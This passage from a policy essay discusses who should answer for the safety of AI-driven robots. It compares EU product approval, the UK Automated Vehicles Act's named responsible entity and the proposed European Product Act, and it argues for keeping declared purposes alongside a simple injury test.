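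Proving safety would be expensive. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a rough guide to the risk that may be acceptable. With testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to be 95% confident of meeting that rate, which is why simulation and audits matter so much. Streets are already hard to simulate, and a simulated kitchen would also have to include wet food, steam and pets.

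The humanoid's maker would apply for its approval, as a carmaker does, and the integrator would apply for a factory cell. The model supplier couldn't apply because it has no machine to test. An importer couldn't sell humanoids without the maker's test records, so it wouldn't later have to answer for software it had never been able to examine.

### A named company that answers for the driving

Unlike the EU approval, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, requires an "authorised self-driving entity" before the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself. This company, which could be the carmaker or the software developer, is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle drives safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to do the job. The government can fine it or withdraw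 the authorisation. In 2025, the government was aiming to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while it is driving itself. If someone is hurt, a British law from 2018 normally makes the vehicle's insurer pay first, so the injured person doesn't have to find out whether the sensor or the software failed. The insurer can then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault.

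The responsible company is easy to choose for a home robot like NEO, because 1X makes the robot, the model and the updates. The choice is harder for the factory cell, because the integrator built it but the supplier of a hosted model can change the cell's behaviour overnight. A five-person integrator could hardly promise that the cell will stay safe unless the supplier agreed to keep the old version running, give notice of changes and share what it knows about failures. The role would therefore put pressure on both companies to sign the kind of agreement that machine builders lost when machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the supplier still refused, the cell would have no responsible company and couldn't operate.

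The trade union leaders Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani argue in Social Europe that accountability should rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy new technology, and not with workers. Those three groups could still blame each other, whereas the British system requires one responsible party to be named before the vehicle goes on the road.

Protecting the user from responsibility is harder to justify for a robot than for a self-driving car. A passenger chooses a destination and the car decides how to get there, but someone who tells a robot to hold a ladder has chosen the dangerous action itself. It would be fair to protect a family member who asked for the pasta to be drained from responsibility for how the robot carried the pan, but not someone who told the robot to throw the pan.

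The Act also needs a standard of good driving. Its safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A similar standard for robots would settle whether courts should compare a humanoid robot that cooks with a careful human cook or with an appliance such as a kettle, but cooking has no equivalent of the Highway Code.

Rules are also easier to enforce for cars than for robots, because cars have number plates and compulsory insurance, and the police can stop them. The nurse's robot arm has no plates or insurance, and it never leaves her desk, so the police are unlikely to come across it. A duty to name a responsible company would work for robots that companies sell or rent, and perhaps for strong machines that owners had to register, but hobbyists would either ignore it or name themselves as the responsible party.

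### The European Product Act and what it might change

The EU's main chance to reconsider declared purposes is its planned reform of the general framework for products. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes the European Product Act as a label for three separate reviews of the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standards. It expected the proposals in September. A paper from the Council of the EU (2026) describes two expected laws, a Product Act that merges the framework and market surveillance, and a separate regulation on standards.

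The Commission proposed the regulation on standards on 6 October 2026. This is the only part of the package it has clearly published. An overview by the law firm MAAK Law, which cites documents up to 9 October, lists no proposal for the Product Act itself, though the Commission published its evaluation of the market surveillance rules on that date.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support conformity. This would help robot makers, who are still waiting for usable AI standards, but four years is still long for a product whose model may change every few months.

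The other reform ideas made public so far are mostly about enforcement. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a fee to pay for market surveillance and centralise enforcement. In *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC also asks for stronger rules on placing consumer products on the market. These changes could make it easier to stop a marketplace from selling unsafe robot kits, but they wouldn't help an inspector decide the intended purpose of a robot that takes spoken requests.

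There is also no new liability law to fill the gap. The European Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, and MAAK Law notes that the Commission's plans for 2026 included no initiative on the subject. *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) urges legislators to focus on agreeing quickly on pending proposals, so a rethink of intended purpose seems unlikely soon.

### Why keep declared purposes

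One good reason not to hurry is that a declared purpose makes obligations more predictable. The integrator of the pump factory's cell can write "housings of up to five kilograms" and start work. A duty to match the state of the art is much less predictable, because a filter that was adequate in March may be out of date by October if a competitor publishes a better one.

Declared purposes also make testing finite. If the cell has five programs, handles four kinds of housing and works under three levels of light, the integrator has 60 combinations to test and can try each one fifty times in a few weeks. Nobody can count the combinations for "anything a worker might ask". Rules that do not depend on a declared purpose still need some limit of this kind, since an approval authority can test a robot only for conditions and tasks that somebody has written down.

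The difference would affect small firms most. In the July amendment, the European Union says that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and that joint standards for AI and product law should reduce their legal uncertainty, repeated testing and costs. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Davide Galli, president of the small-business association SMEUnited, welcomes a change that could bring such firms a presumption of conformity sooner. But experts can only write a detailed standard for a product if they know roughly what it does, as they do with wood saws. Without declared uses, small firms would have fewer standards to follow and would have to pay for more of their own research, while a large model supplier could afford thousands of tests.

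The argument that declaring a purpose gives firms predictability is strongest when the purpose is specific. A company that sells a humanoid robot for "household chores" gets little predictability from its declaration, and its customers get even less. A rule that does not depend on a declared purpose would not always cost a small firm more, because it could require the model supplier to do tests that the integrator now has to do.

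The most sensible change is probably to keep the declaration of purpose and add a short injury test that anyone can reproduce and that applies regardless of the purpose stated in the manual. The pump factory's integrator might need an afternoon of testing with a silicone hand, while the maker of a humanoid could need months of testing in model kitchens. That difference seems fair, because only the humanoid's maker offers its machine for housework.
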